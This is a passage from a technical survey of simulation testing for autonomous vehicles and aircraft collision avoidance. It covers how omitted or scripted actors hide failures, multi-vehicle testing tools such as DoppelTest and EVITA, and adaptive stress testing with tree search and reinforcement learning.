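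When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than its limit of 7 m/s². Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After that second, braking up to the limit could no longer prevent the crash, so the software began to slow the car only gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

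The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. The investigation also found that the software did not explicitly account for jaywalking, a common behavior. Operators told investigators that they had met jaywalking pedestrians during testing, and Uber's training prepared them for this. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but those trips can't all be counted as successes for the software because operators were there to take over when it made a mistake.

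One pedestrian, one bicycle and one car were enough to produce this failure, provided that the pedestrian crossed where she was not supposed to. After the crash, Uber simulated the same circumstances with software from September 2018. According to the company, the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her path and braked in time. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. It used a standard Volvo of the same model, with the factory emergency braking that Uber had switched off in its test car. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

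So once somebody knew what to include, the encounter was simple enough to reproduce in a simulator and even on a test track. A scenario with ten pedestrians who all kept to the crosswalk would still have left it out.

### A reaction causes the conflict

In some failures, the system under test creates danger by changing what another actor does. A scripted actor cannot take part in such a failure.

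Each factor p(xₜ | sₜ) in the formula for a trajectory's probability depends on the current state, which includes the position and speed of the system under test. A reactive driver can therefore be more likely to brake when the car is close. If the other actor follows a script, its movements no longer depend on the state. Every trajectory in which that actor responds to the car lies outside S, unless the script happens to match the response.

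In an ACAS X failure that Koren and colleagues describe, the pilots' responses to the system's instructions brought two aircraft too close together. If a tester had fixed both flight paths in advance, the instructions would have had no effect. The aircraft would have passed at the same distance with or without ACAS X, so the test could not have shown the system preventing or causing a collision. However, modeling the pilots introduces a new source of error, because pilots who responded faster or slower than the modeled ones might have passed safely.

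This problem is easier to overlook on the road, because a car can avoid many collisions without anyone else's cooperation. But other drivers still react to the car. If it slows down because its software is unsure what lies ahead, a waiting driver may think it is letting them go. If the car then speeds up again, both vehicles head for the same space. A simulated driver who pulls out at a fixed time would collide with the car only by coincidence.

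### An event between two others reaches the system

The system can also become involved in an accident that starts between other people. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. She was injured but survived.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to work out what had gone wrong. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The other car was in the adjacent lane, about one car length ahead. The taxi's sensors detected the first impact, and the taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it also hit the woman. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* adds that the taxi had accurately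 detected, classified and tracked her before the other car struck her.

The taxi's response to the collision was a separate failure. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi continued after hitting the woman instead of making an emergency stop. In a recall notice quoted by NHTSA, Cruise explained that after some collisions its software could cause a car to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. One such case was a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of" the car.

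Several common simplifications would put this second failure outside S. A scenario with one pedestrian and no other traffic has no second car to knock the pedestrian down. If simulated pedestrians always stay on their feet, none can end up underneath a car. Many simulated runs also end at contact, as in the crosswalk scenario described earlier. Such a run records a collision but stops before the car can pull over, so it misses the dragging even if the scenario includes the second car and a pedestrian who falls.

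The public evidence establishes the sequence of events and the software defect, but it comes largely from investigators Cruise paid. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who analyzed the crash from their findings, notes that the published technical analysis is redacted.

### Many copies of the system fail together

A company's driverless cars usually all run the same software, so a software fault found in one car affects the whole fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that all 950 recalled units of its collision-detection software had the defect.

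Two Waymo crashes in Phoenix in December 2023 illustrate the problem. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, so that the pickup extended across a turn lane and part of a traffic lane. One Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The damage was minor and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in February 2024 and explained that it had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup wasn't facing the direction it was traveling.

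Suppose the software makes this mistake with one towed vehicle in a thousand. If the two cars' errors were independent, the chance that both would hit a given vehicle would be one in a million. If the cause is something about the towed vehicle, such as its angle, a second car that meets it will very probably make the same mistake, and the chance is close to one in a thousand. In both cases, the average is two collisions per thousand vehicles that both cars meet. A simulation with a single copy of the software can therefore estimate the average correctly but will not show that the collisions come in groups.

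A simulation with one Waymo car could have revealed this error if it had included a pickup towed at that angle. Other failures occur only when there are many copies of a system.

On December 20, 2025, a power outage left traffic signals dark across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

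This can happen suddenly. Suppose twenty employees each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, even though each car behaves as it did before. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes.

A simulation of one car at one dark signal would show the car stopping, asking a remote employee, getting an answer and driving on. Repeating it a million times would not reveal a backlog, because the backlog depends on how many other cars are asking. Treating the signals as independent would also hide the problem, since one power fault can put out hundreds of them together. A tester who counts only collisions as failures would miss a fleet that blocks the streets without hitting anything. Simulations with several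 autonomous vehicles can include such interactions if they also include what the vehicles share, such as the remote employees.

### Collisions that real drivers would avoid

Simplification can also cause the opposite error, in which the simulator produces collisions that would hardly ever happen on a real road. This usually happens because the other actors do not react, as with the replayed car that runs into one braking at a junction.

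In a simple example, two cars are traveling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 m/s), 20 meters apart. The front car is the system under test, and it brakes at 4 m/s². If the rear car replays a recording in which it holds its speed, the gap after t seconds is 20 − 2t² meters. The gap closes after about 3.2 seconds, and the simulator records a collision at a closing speed of roughly 28 miles per hour.

If the driver behind instead brakes equally hard after one second, their car travels 13.4 meters farther than the one in front and stops 6.6 meters behind it. Any driver who reacts within about 1.5 seconds avoids the collision.

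Both sets of Apollo experiments are open to this error because the other vehicles followed routes and speeds that the solver had set in advance. In one collision that Cheng and colleagues found, Apollo continues a lane change although another vehicle is close by in the target lane. A human driving that vehicle might have slowed down. Cheng and colleagues replayed the failures to check that they could reproduce them, but a replay repeats the other vehicle's behavior along with Apollo's. Tian and colleagues excluded violations that resulted from illegal actions by other road users, which removes some unrealistic cases, but a driver who has done nothing illegal up to that point can still fail to brake for a car that cuts in.

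An alert driver might therefore have prevented some of the seven kinds of violation that needed two other road users. The side-by-side case still shows a fault in Apollo, which should not treat two vehicles as one even if another driver would have braked in time.

False collisions raise the estimate of P(F | S), which can make a simplified test look cautious. They do not make up for the missing real collisions, because the number of false collisions inside S is unrelated to the number of real ones outside it. Engineers also have to spend time reviewing them. If the engineers respond by making the car brake less readily, so that the replayed vehicle behind no longer hits it, they may make the car more dangerous for a pedestrian in front.

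Reactive drivers remove many of these false collisions, but they can hide real ones if they are too alert. In the braking example, a simulated driver who always reacts after one second never hits the car, but a driver who takes two seconds hits it every time. If no simulated driver is that slow, those collisions also lie outside S.

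## Do scenarios with more actors reveal more failures?

Adding actors to a simulator, or letting them react, makes more failures possible, but a tester will not necessarily find more of them. With a fixed amount of computing time, many small scenarios might reveal more failures than a few crowded ones. The most informative experiments therefore give both approaches the same computing time.

### Several copies of the same driving software

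In most simulated tests, one car runs the driving software and simple programs move everyone else. *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, by Huai, Chen and colleagues, introduces DoppelTest, a method that puts several cars in the same scene, each running its own copy of Baidu's Apollo 7.0. Every car is being tested while also serving as traffic that reacts to the others.

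Copies of Apollo have no built-in way to detect each other. DoppelTest reads each car's position, heading and speed from the copy of Apollo driving it, draws a box of the car's size at that position, and passes the box to the other copies as if their sensors had detected it. This bypasses the perception software, as the earlier Apollo experiments did.

The solver is a genetic algorithm, which runs a batch of scenarios, keeps the most promising, and makes new ones by altering and recombining them. It chooses each car's starting point, departure time and destination, sets the traffic lights, and can add pedestrians who follow a fixed path at a constant speed. It can also add or remove cars during the search. Huai and colleagues scored each scenario on four measures: how close a car came to another road user, how many kinds of decision the cars made, how many of the planned paths crossed, and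 how many violations occurred. Each scenario ran for up to 30 seconds on a map of a real street in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and one by stop signs.

In 240 hours the solver found 165 scenarios with violations. Huai and colleagues checked them by hand and set aside 42 in which a pedestrian had walked into a slow-moving car. They traced the other 123 to eight kinds of fault.

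| Fault in Apollo | Violations |
|---|---|
| Reacts too late when another road user changes direction | 41 |
| Rolls past a stop sign without stopping completely | 33 |
| Does not plan around a road user moving slowly into its path | 19 |
| Predicts another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Passes a stopped vehicle in the oncoming lane and hits another vehicle on returning | 9 |
| Stops on the line at a traffic light, then drives on through red | 5 |
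| Overtakes at a junction where it should give way | 2 |
| Fails to find a route that exists | 2 |

Collisions account for 83 of the 123 violations. The other 40 are rolling stops, run red lights and routing failures, which a single car could in principle have on an empty road.

For comparison, Huai and colleagues spent another 240 hours testing one copy of Apollo among vehicles that held a constant speed and ignored traffic rules and other road users. This produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions, about 13 times as many as the 83. The researchers judged the other vehicle solely responsible in every one. In 1,097 cases, that vehicle hit the Apollo car from behind while the Apollo car was cruising normally or waiting at a stop line.

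The time budget was equal, but the experiment did not isolate the number of actors, because the baseline also had several other vehicles. The baseline differed in how those vehicles behaved and in using random generation instead of the genetic algorithm. The result is strong evidence that actors that never react can fill a test with false collisions. It is weaker evidence about whether scripted vehicles can expose real faults under a guided search, which is how earlier experiments by Tian and colleagues found several faults in Apollo.

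One of the most complex collisions DoppelTest found involves three cars. The first pulls into the oncoming lane to pass the second, which has stopped. A third car approaches in that lane with the right of way, so the first car stops across the center line to let it through. The third car's software treats the first car as a stationary obstacle, so the third car starts to go around it, but stops because the second car is in the way. The first car then continues back into its own lane and hits the second car, which is by now moving at 10 m/s.

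All three drivers are copies of Apollo, and each reacts to the others. Yet Huai and colleagues state that two copies are enough to produce every kind of fault in the table, along with pedestrians and traffic signals where needed.

### Searching for interactions instead of crashes

Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, also fill their scenarios with autonomous cars, but try to use as few as possible. In their first example, an autonomous car avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second autonomous car replaces the scripted vehicle, with the same start and destination, the two collide. Each car is now reacting to the other's adjustments, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side.

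Both versions have two vehicles, so the example concerns the vehicles' reactions rather than their number. It shows only that such a collision can happen. In other cases, a reactive car will avoid a collision that a scripted one would have caused, and one pair of runs cannot show which outcome is more common.

Their method, called EVITA, searches for *interactions*. An autonomous car repeatedly plans its path for the next few seconds. EVITA counts an interaction when the car has changed its plan since the previous time step and something in the scene probably caused the change.

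Cavaleri and colleagues tested EVITA on Apollo and on FrenetiX, an open-source program that plans a car's path. FrenetiX computes a new plan at every step even if nothing has happened, so EVITA has to work out whether the plan has really changed. Let pⱼ be the position that the old plan gives for a future time step j, and qⱼ the position that the new plan gives for the same step. EVITA adds up the distances between them over the steps that both plans cover:

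D = ‖p₁ − q₁‖ + ‖p₂ − q₂‖ + … + ‖pₕ − qₕ‖

If D exceeds a threshold, EVITA counts the car as having replanned. Two plans that overlap for 30 steps and lie half a meter apart at each step would give D = 15 meters. EVITA then checks whether another vehicle was within a set distance at the moment of replanning. The second condition is easier to check with Apollo, because the planning software attaches a reason to its decision, such as a particular vehicle or traffic light.

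Cavaleri and colleagues accept that some of the interactions they count with FrenetiX will be false, because a nearby vehicle is not always the cause of a change of plan. They say the effect appeared negligible in a sample they inspected.

EVITA also records how each plan changed. It compares where the old and new plans end and classifies the shift as forward, backward, left, right or one of the four diagonals. A backward shift usually means the car now plans to slow down, and a shift to the left may mean a lane change.

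The solver has three goals:

- It maximizes the number of interactions in a scenario.
- It maximizes the difference between the scenario and all those already tried. For each scenario, EVITA lists how many changes of plan it saw in each direction, then measures the distance to the most similar earlier list. If one scenario had five shifts to the left and two backward, and the closest earlier one had two and six, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5.
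- It minimizes the number of autonomous cars.

These goals conflict because adding cars usually adds interactions. EVITA compares scenarios on each goal separately, using NSGA-II, the same genetic algorithm as DoppelTest. One scenario ranks above another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The algorithm can therefore keep both a two-car scenario with 30 interactions and a five-car scenario with 60. A five-car scenario with 30 would rank below the two-car one, unless its interactions were more unusual.

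The three goals do not include causing a collision. DoppelTest rewards violations directly, and Cavaleri and colleagues argue that this leads it to find the same problems repeatedly.

### Which method found more?

Cavaleri and colleagues adapted DoppelTest to run with FrenetiX, then ran each method ten times on each of five maps of real highways and suburban roads, for three hours per run. EVITA produced more interactions than DoppelTest on all five maps, as well as more kinds of collision. It also produced more collisions in total on four of the maps, but there was no significant difference on the fifth, a suburban road in Cologne.

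In tests of Apollo on the Sunnyvale street that Huai and colleagues had used, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds and DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. EVITA also exposed more speeding and red-light violations, and slightly more stop-sign violations. The setup description gives a budget of 24 hours for these runs, but the results give 12 CPU-hours. The output fits 12 hours better, since EVITA generated roughly 500 scenarios per run at 76 to 92 seconds each.

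A "kind of collision" here is a combination of the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle between the cars, which gives 968 possibilities. One software fault can cause several kinds of collision, so the 14 kinds cannot be compared with the eight faults in the DoppelTest table. Many of the collisions happened at relative speeds of around 10 or 20 km/h and came from failed attempts to overtake.

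Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. Their FrenetiX results fit this, but their Apollo results fit it less well. With Apollo, DoppelTest produced about as many interactions as EVITA and slightly more kinds of interaction, but less than a third as many kinds of collision.

The results also suggest that adding cars is not enough to reveal more failures. On the FrenetiX maps, most of EVITA's scenarios had two to four cars, while most of DoppelTest's had five to eight. EVITA generally found more collisions despite using fewer cars. But on two of the maps, EVITA also generated many scenarios with seven or eight cars, even though its third goal was to avoid them. Cavaleri and colleagues suggest that some roads produce a wide variety of interactions only when there are many vehicles.

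DoppelTest had different goals, so its weaker results cannot be attributed to the extra cars. Both methods also put at least two autonomous cars into every scenario. Cavaleri and colleagues did not compare either method with a test that puts a single autonomous car among scripted vehicles, so their experiment does not measure how many failures such a test would miss.

Some failures, by definition, involve several autonomous cars. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) presents a testing platform that can run any number of autonomous cars in the widely used CARLA simulator, and includes 12 driving systems and five search methods. In one example, three cars run by the same software block each other and none of them moves. A scripted vehicle would have driven on regardless, or stayed still for reasons unrelated to the car under test. Cheng and colleagues offer the deadlock as a demonstration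 and say that systematic experiments are still to come, so the example doesn't show how often deadlocks occur or how much testing it takes to find one.

### Taking the actors away again

Engineers who find a failure in a crowded scenario usually want to make the scenario smaller. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that generated scenarios contain many vehicles and other elements that contribute nothing to the failure, which makes it hard to see what influenced the car. They define *scenario simplification* as finding a smallest set of the scenario's elements with which the failure still occurs.

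The standard technique, *delta debugging*, comes from software engineering. An engineer removes part of the input that made a program fail and runs the program again. If it still fails, the removed part wasn't needed to cause the failure and stays out. Otherwise, the engineer puts it back and tries removing another part.

Suppose a car crashes in a scenario with eight other vehicles. An engineer can delete one vehicle at a time, replaying the run after each deletion. One pass takes eight runs, whereas trying every subset would take 2⁸ = 256. Removing several vehicles at once can be even faster if most are irrelevant. Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang (2022) applied this kind of reduction to driving scenarios to generate a minimal scenario that shows the same failure.

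Removing vehicles one at a time does not guarantee the smallest scenario. Suppose vehicles A and B are enough to cause the crash, and so are C, D and E. An engineer who deletes A first will end up with three vehicles instead of two. Driving software can also behave slightly differently each time it runs. If the crash recurs in only 80% of replays, an engineer who replays once after removing an irrelevant vehicle will wrongly conclude that it was needed a fifth of the time.

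Reactive actors complicate the method further. If the other vehicles follow a script, deleting one doesn't change how the rest move, but if they react, deleting one may make another arrive half a second earlier. This can prevent the crash even though the deleted vehicle was nowhere near it.

The available counts suggest that few actors remain after reduction. Tian and colleagues removed road users one at a time and found that no type of Apollo violation needed more than two of them. Their vehicles were scripted, so removing one did not change how the others moved. Huai and colleagues similarly state that two copies of Apollo are enough for all eight of their faults.

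### One trigger does not mean one actor

The number seems even smaller in *ROCAS*, in which Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) analyzed 144 simulated accidents involving Apollo and a research system called LAV. They took the accidents from earlier studies, including DoppelTest, and sorted them into 12 types, naming a single triggering entity for each. That entity is another road user in ten types, a building in one and a traffic light in one.

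Shaw and colleagues group ROCAS with the work of Arcaini and colleagues as ways of reducing a scenario to its essential actors, but the procedures differ. Delta debugging removes parts of the scenario as long as the failure persists, whereas ROCAS looks for a small change to the surroundings that makes the failure go away.

ROCAS replays the accident and uses a genetic algorithm to alter the position, speed, direction, color or presence of the other road users and objects. The algorithm favors small changes to few of them, especially those close to the car and in front of it, and changes that keep everyone's path similar to the original. ROCAS then varies the driving software's settings in the same way to look for one that would have prevented the accident.

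In the simplest case, Apollo misclassifies a slowly moving car as stationary and hits it. The car is moving at 0.98 m/s, and Apollo classifies anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary. Raising the other car's speed to 1.2 m/s prevents the collision, and so does lowering Apollo's threshold to 0.50 m/s.

This is a good way to find a cause, but it does not show how many actors a failure needs. If a crash happens only when vehicles A and B are both present, changing A alone is enough to prevent it, so ROCAS will report one trigger. In one of the 12 types, for example, Apollo stops behind two stationary vehicles although there is room to drive between them. Shifting the right-hand vehicle slightly solves the problem, so ROCAS reports that vehicle as the trigger, but there would be no gap to misjudge without the vehicle on the left. The algorithm also tries to change as few things as possible,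 so the finding of one trigger per type is partly a product of the method.

### Needed for the failure, or only for finding it?

A failure that can be reproduced with two cars may still be easier to find by simulating five. Suppose that any two cars in a scene collide in one run out of 10,000, whether or not other cars are present. Five cars form ten pairs, so a five-car run has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, ten times the chance in a two-car run. Even if a five-car run takes four times as long to simulate, the tester finds two and a half times as many collisions per hour.

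Real scenes are less favorable, because many pairs of cars never come near each other, and simulating a copy of the full driving software for every car can take a lot of computing time. Whether adding cars reveals more failures in the same computing time depends on the road and the software. To measure this, a tester would keep the solver, its goals, the driving software and the total computing time the same, change only the maximum number of cars, and then remove cars from each failing scenario to see which ones the failure needed. Neither of the equal-time comparisons does this. Debugging studies don't answer the question either, because they start from failures already found and leave out the effort of finding them.

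Extra cars can also help by bringing two others into an unusual position. In the three-car collision that Huai and colleagues describe, the third car's approach made the first car stop across the center line, but the third car was not involved in the impact. An engineer who knows this can leave the third car out and build its effect into the starting state, with the first car already across the line and the second about to move off.

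A tester who didn't already know about the collision would have had little reason to choose that starting state from the hundreds of thousands available to two cars. The two-car version also can't show how often the collision would happen, because that depends on how often an oncoming car leaves another stranded across the line. To estimate that, the tester has to include the third car again.

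## How does adaptive stress testing find failures without restricting the actors?

A scenario that keeps every actor and action has too many possible trajectories to test them all, and random sampling rarely produces a failure. *Adaptive stress testing* keeps the full scenario but changes how the tester chooses disturbances. A reinforcement-learning solver controls the pedestrians, pilots or ships, learns from each run, and searches for the most probable way to make the system fail. Researchers first applied the method in 2015, to the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe the method in full in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and report the main findings from their tests of ACAS X.

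The solver chooses disturbances x₁, …, xₙ to

maximize p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Without the condition that the scenario end in failure, the search would return a pedestrian who walks calmly across while the car waits. If the search ignored probability, it might return a driver who swerves into the car's lane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues point out that in many settings a solver can almost always reach some failure of this kind, so finding one means little unless it is reasonably likely.

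The simulator needs only the three commands already described for the crosswalk, which researchers call Initialize, Step and IsTerminal. None of them depends on the number of actors, so a tester could in principle attach the same solver to an intersection with twenty vehicles.

### How the reward selects the most likely failure

In its simplest form, the solver's reward has three cases:

- 0 when the run ends in a failure
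- −α when the run ends without one, where α is a large number
- log P(a) at every other step, where P(a) is the probability of the disturbance a that the solver chose

The reward uses the logarithm of each step's probability because reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while the probability of a trajectory is the product of its steps' probabilities. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of that product, so a trajectory with a larger sum is also more probable.

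Some papers, including Koren and colleagues' short account of the method, print a minus sign in front of this term. Taken literally, the minus sign would reward improbable disturbances, the opposite of what their explanation describes. The version above uses the same sign as Lee and colleagues.

Three invented trajectories show how the reward works, with α set to 10,000 and natural logarithms.

| Trajectory | Probability | Sum of log P(a) | Reward at the end | Total |
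|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian crosses normally and the car stops | 0.9 | −0.1 | −10,000 | −10,000.1 |
| The pedestrian leaps in front of the car | 10⁻⁹ | −20.7 | 0 | −20.7 |
| The pedestrian drifts toward the car while the sensors slightly misjudge the distance | 10⁻⁶ | −13.8 | 0 | −13.8 |

The third trajectory, the drift, has the highest total. Both collisions score higher than the safe crossing because they avoid the penalty, and the drift scores higher than the leap because it is a thousand times more probable.

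The result depends on α being large enough. If α were only 10, the safe crossing would have the highest score, −10.1, and the solver would learn to produce ordinary crossings. The penalty α has to exceed the points deducted for the most likely failure. Testers don't know that number in advance, so they choose a very large α.

### Searching with random seeds

Lee and colleagues tested a version of ACAS X that was a compiled program. The solver could not read the program's internal state, or save the simulation at a promising point and return to it later.

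Adaptive stress testing can work with a simulator whose state is hidden by controlling its random numbers. A random-number generator produces the same numbers every time it starts from the same *seed*. At each step the solver picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. Replaying the list of seeds from the beginning reproduces the run exactly, so the solver can use the list in place of the hidden state.

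To choose the seeds, they used *Monte Carlo tree search*. The solver builds a tree in which each branch is a seed and each path from the root is the beginning of a run. Every new run follows the tree for as long as it can, adds one new point where it leaves the tree, and continues with random seeds to the end. The solver then uses the run's total reward to update its estimates for the branches it followed. At each point s in the tree, it takes the seed a with the highest value of

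Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average reward of the runs in which the solver chose seed a at s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the solver chose a there. The second term favors seeds that the solver has rarely tried. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. After 100 visits, a seed tried twice gets a bonus of about 152 and one tried 50 times gets about 30, so the solver chooses the first seed over the second unless the first seed's average reward is at least 121 lower.

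The solver has so many possible seeds that it could keep trying new ones and never return to a good one. *Progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new seed only while the number already tried at that point is below kN(s)^α, where N(s) is the number of visits to that point. This α is unrelated to the penalty. With the paper's settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the solver has tried about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

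This search doesn't restrict the actors in principle, but it is more likely to find some failures than others. Random seeds draw disturbances in their natural proportions, so only about three of those 320 first steps would have a disturbance at least as rare as one in a hundred. The solver would probably never try a one-in-ten-thousand disturbance at that step. It is better suited to combining several mildly unusual disturbances than to finding a single extreme one.

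### Near misses between aircraft

ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. Lee and colleagues counted a run as a failure if two aircraft broke the 500-foot and 100-foot separation rule described earlier. They drew 100 pairs of starting positions from a statistical model of American radar data and ran the simulation up to 2,000 times from each pair. The solver found a failure from 18 of the pairs. For the other 82, nobody can tell from the search whether a failure was impossible or the solver missed one.

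In one failure, several ordinary events combine. The first pilot receives a climb instruction from ACAS X but takes five seconds to respond. In that time the two aircraft cross in altitude, so the first one begins its climb from below the other and moves back toward it. ACAS X later reverses the instruction, but the pilot's delay makes the reversal too late. The aircraft are also turning toward each other, which leaves less time. Lee and colleagues report that few of the failures had a single cause.

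They also ran tree search and plain Monte Carlo simulation on a laptop with the same time limits. Tree search found more failures as the limit increased. Monte Carlo simulation found none at any of the limits they tried.

With three aircraft, the solver found failures from 25 of 100 starts. In several of them, all three aircraft received an instruction to keep the same vertical speed, so they continued toward each other without separating in altitude. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages to settle which will climb and which will descend. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they go above and below it. In these failures, all three received conflicting messages, so none changed its vertical course.

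A simulation with two aircraft could never produce this failure, because it requires one aircraft to receive conflicting messages from two others. It is therefore some of the clearest evidence that leaving out an actor can hide a fault. The developers told Lee and colleagues that they already knew of the problem. The higher success rate with three aircraft is weaker evidence. In those tests, the researchers placed the aircraft on a circle, all flying toward its center, and ran half as many simulations from each start, so the difference between the 25% and 18% rates does not measure the effect of the third aircraft.

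The method can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulators with the same seeds, and rewarded the solver for encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starts and kept the ten highest-scoring trajectories from each. They found 28 trajectories, from 10 different starts, in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 trajectories, from 22 starts, in which only TCAS failed.

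These counts fit other evidence that ACAS X is safer, but they are not failure rates, because the solver searches for failures and several trajectories from one start may be nearly identical. Lee and colleagues cite rates from a Monte Carlo study of almost six million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X.

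Adaptive stress testing allows pilots more freedom than they had in the solver's simulations. The solver controlled how they flew when no instruction was in force. Once ACAS X issued an instruction, they always obeyed, after exactly five seconds for the first instruction and usually three for later ones. The aircraft's sensors made no errors. S, the set of trajectories the simulator can produce, therefore excluded failures in which a pilot ignores an instruction or a sensor misreads an altitude. Lee and colleagues say they may use random models of pilot responses and sensors in future work.

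### Deep reinforcement learning at the crosswalk

In their 2018 crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues replaced the tree with a neural network. At each step, the network outputs the center of a normal distribution, and the solver draws the disturbance from that distribution. The training algorithm limits how far the network can change after each batch of runs. With a network, the solver can adjust a pedestrian's acceleration slightly and test whether the reward improves. A solver that uses seeds cannot do this, because neighboring seeds give unrelated disturbances.

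The table compares the two solvers on three versions of the scenario. Distances are from the center of the car's lane, and a reward closer to zero means the failure was scored as more likely.

| Version | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 meters away | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
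| One pedestrian, 4 meters away | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% as many steps as tree search. That holds for the first and third versions, but in the second, which is easier, it needs 43% as many. These percentages come from multiplying the average for tree search by 100, to represent the repeated searches they considered necessary for confidence in the result. A single search took about 4.9 million steps in the first version, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. Compared with a single search, deep learning needs a sixth as many steps in the first version and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second.

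The network did find collisions with better rewards than tree search in all three scenarios. Part of the difference comes from small sensor errors that tree search left in at nearly every step. When the researchers recalculated tree search's rewards without these errors, they improved to −71, −15 and −104, but were still worse than the network's.

The version with two pedestrians shows a problem with using seeds for several actors. One seed sets both pedestrians' movements, so tree search cannot keep a good movement for one while improving the other's. In tree search's solution, the pedestrian whom the car does not hit accelerates sharply and needlessly. The network sets each pedestrian's acceleration separately, and in its solution the same pedestrian turns slightly and then walks on steadily. The problem grows with the number of actors, because a seed that suits all of them becomes harder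 to find.

Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + M) as the reward instead of log P(a), where M is the *Mahalanobis distance* of each disturbance from the average. For a single number, M is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. For a normal distribution, the logarithm of the probability density is a constant minus M²/2, so the two rewards can rank trajectories differently.

The pedestrian from the first section can gain the same speed by accelerating at 1 m/s² for one step or at 0.1 m/s² for ten. The gradual version is about 90 times more probable, but the sudden one gets the higher reward. The sudden version has M = 3.16 once, for a penalty of log(4.16) = 1.4, while the gradual one has M = 0.316 ten times, for a penalty of 10 × log(1.316) = 2.7. In their 2019 crosswalk study, Koren and Kochenderfer used −M instead, which gives both versions −3.16. The failures with the best rewards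 in these studies may be plausible, but they are not necessarily the most likely under the disturbance model.

### When the reward gives no direction

If the reward has only the three cases above, every run without a collision receives the same penalty, whether the car missed the pedestrian by ten centimeters or ten meters. A well-designed car also fails only after unlikely disturbances, and log P(a) penalizes each of them from the start, so the solver may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure.

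The usual remedy is a *heuristic*, an extra term that gives the solver partial credit for getting closer to a failure. In the 2018 crosswalk study, a run that ends without a collision receives −10,000 − 1,000d, where d is the final distance in meters between the car and the nearest pedestrian. A run scores −15,000 if the pedestrian ends five meters away and −12,000 if the distance is two meters. This difference steers the solver toward moving the pedestrian closer to the car. Lee and colleagues used the aircraft's closest approach during the encounter in the same way.

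A distance term works well when the failure consists of one actor getting close to the car, but it is less helpful when the failure also depends on another actor. In the Apollo collision in which one vehicle hides another, the term rewards the hidden vehicle for approaching but does not reward the first vehicle for moving into the position that hides the second. A tester could write a heuristic for that too, but would first have to think of the failure.

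In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tried to find failures without domain heuristics. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must complete several tasks before scoring. Random play almost never completes them all. Go-Explore saves places it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there.

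In the crosswalk version, the solver keeps a pool of *cells*. Each cell contains a step number, a rounded version of the disturbance at that step, and the list of disturbances that led to it. To start a run, the solver chooses a cell and replays its list, then continues with random disturbances. It is more likely to choose cells with a high estimated reward and cells it has seldom visited. It adds any new cells to the pool. If it reaches a known cell with a better score or by a shorter route, the new list replaces the old one.

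Suppose a failure requires two disturbances at different times, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring at random. A solver that starts every run from the beginning needs a million runs on average. If a cell already holds a run that includes the first disturbance, and the solver keeps returning to that cell, a thousand more runs may be enough. But the useful cell can't be identified in advance, so the solver has to divide its runs among many cells.

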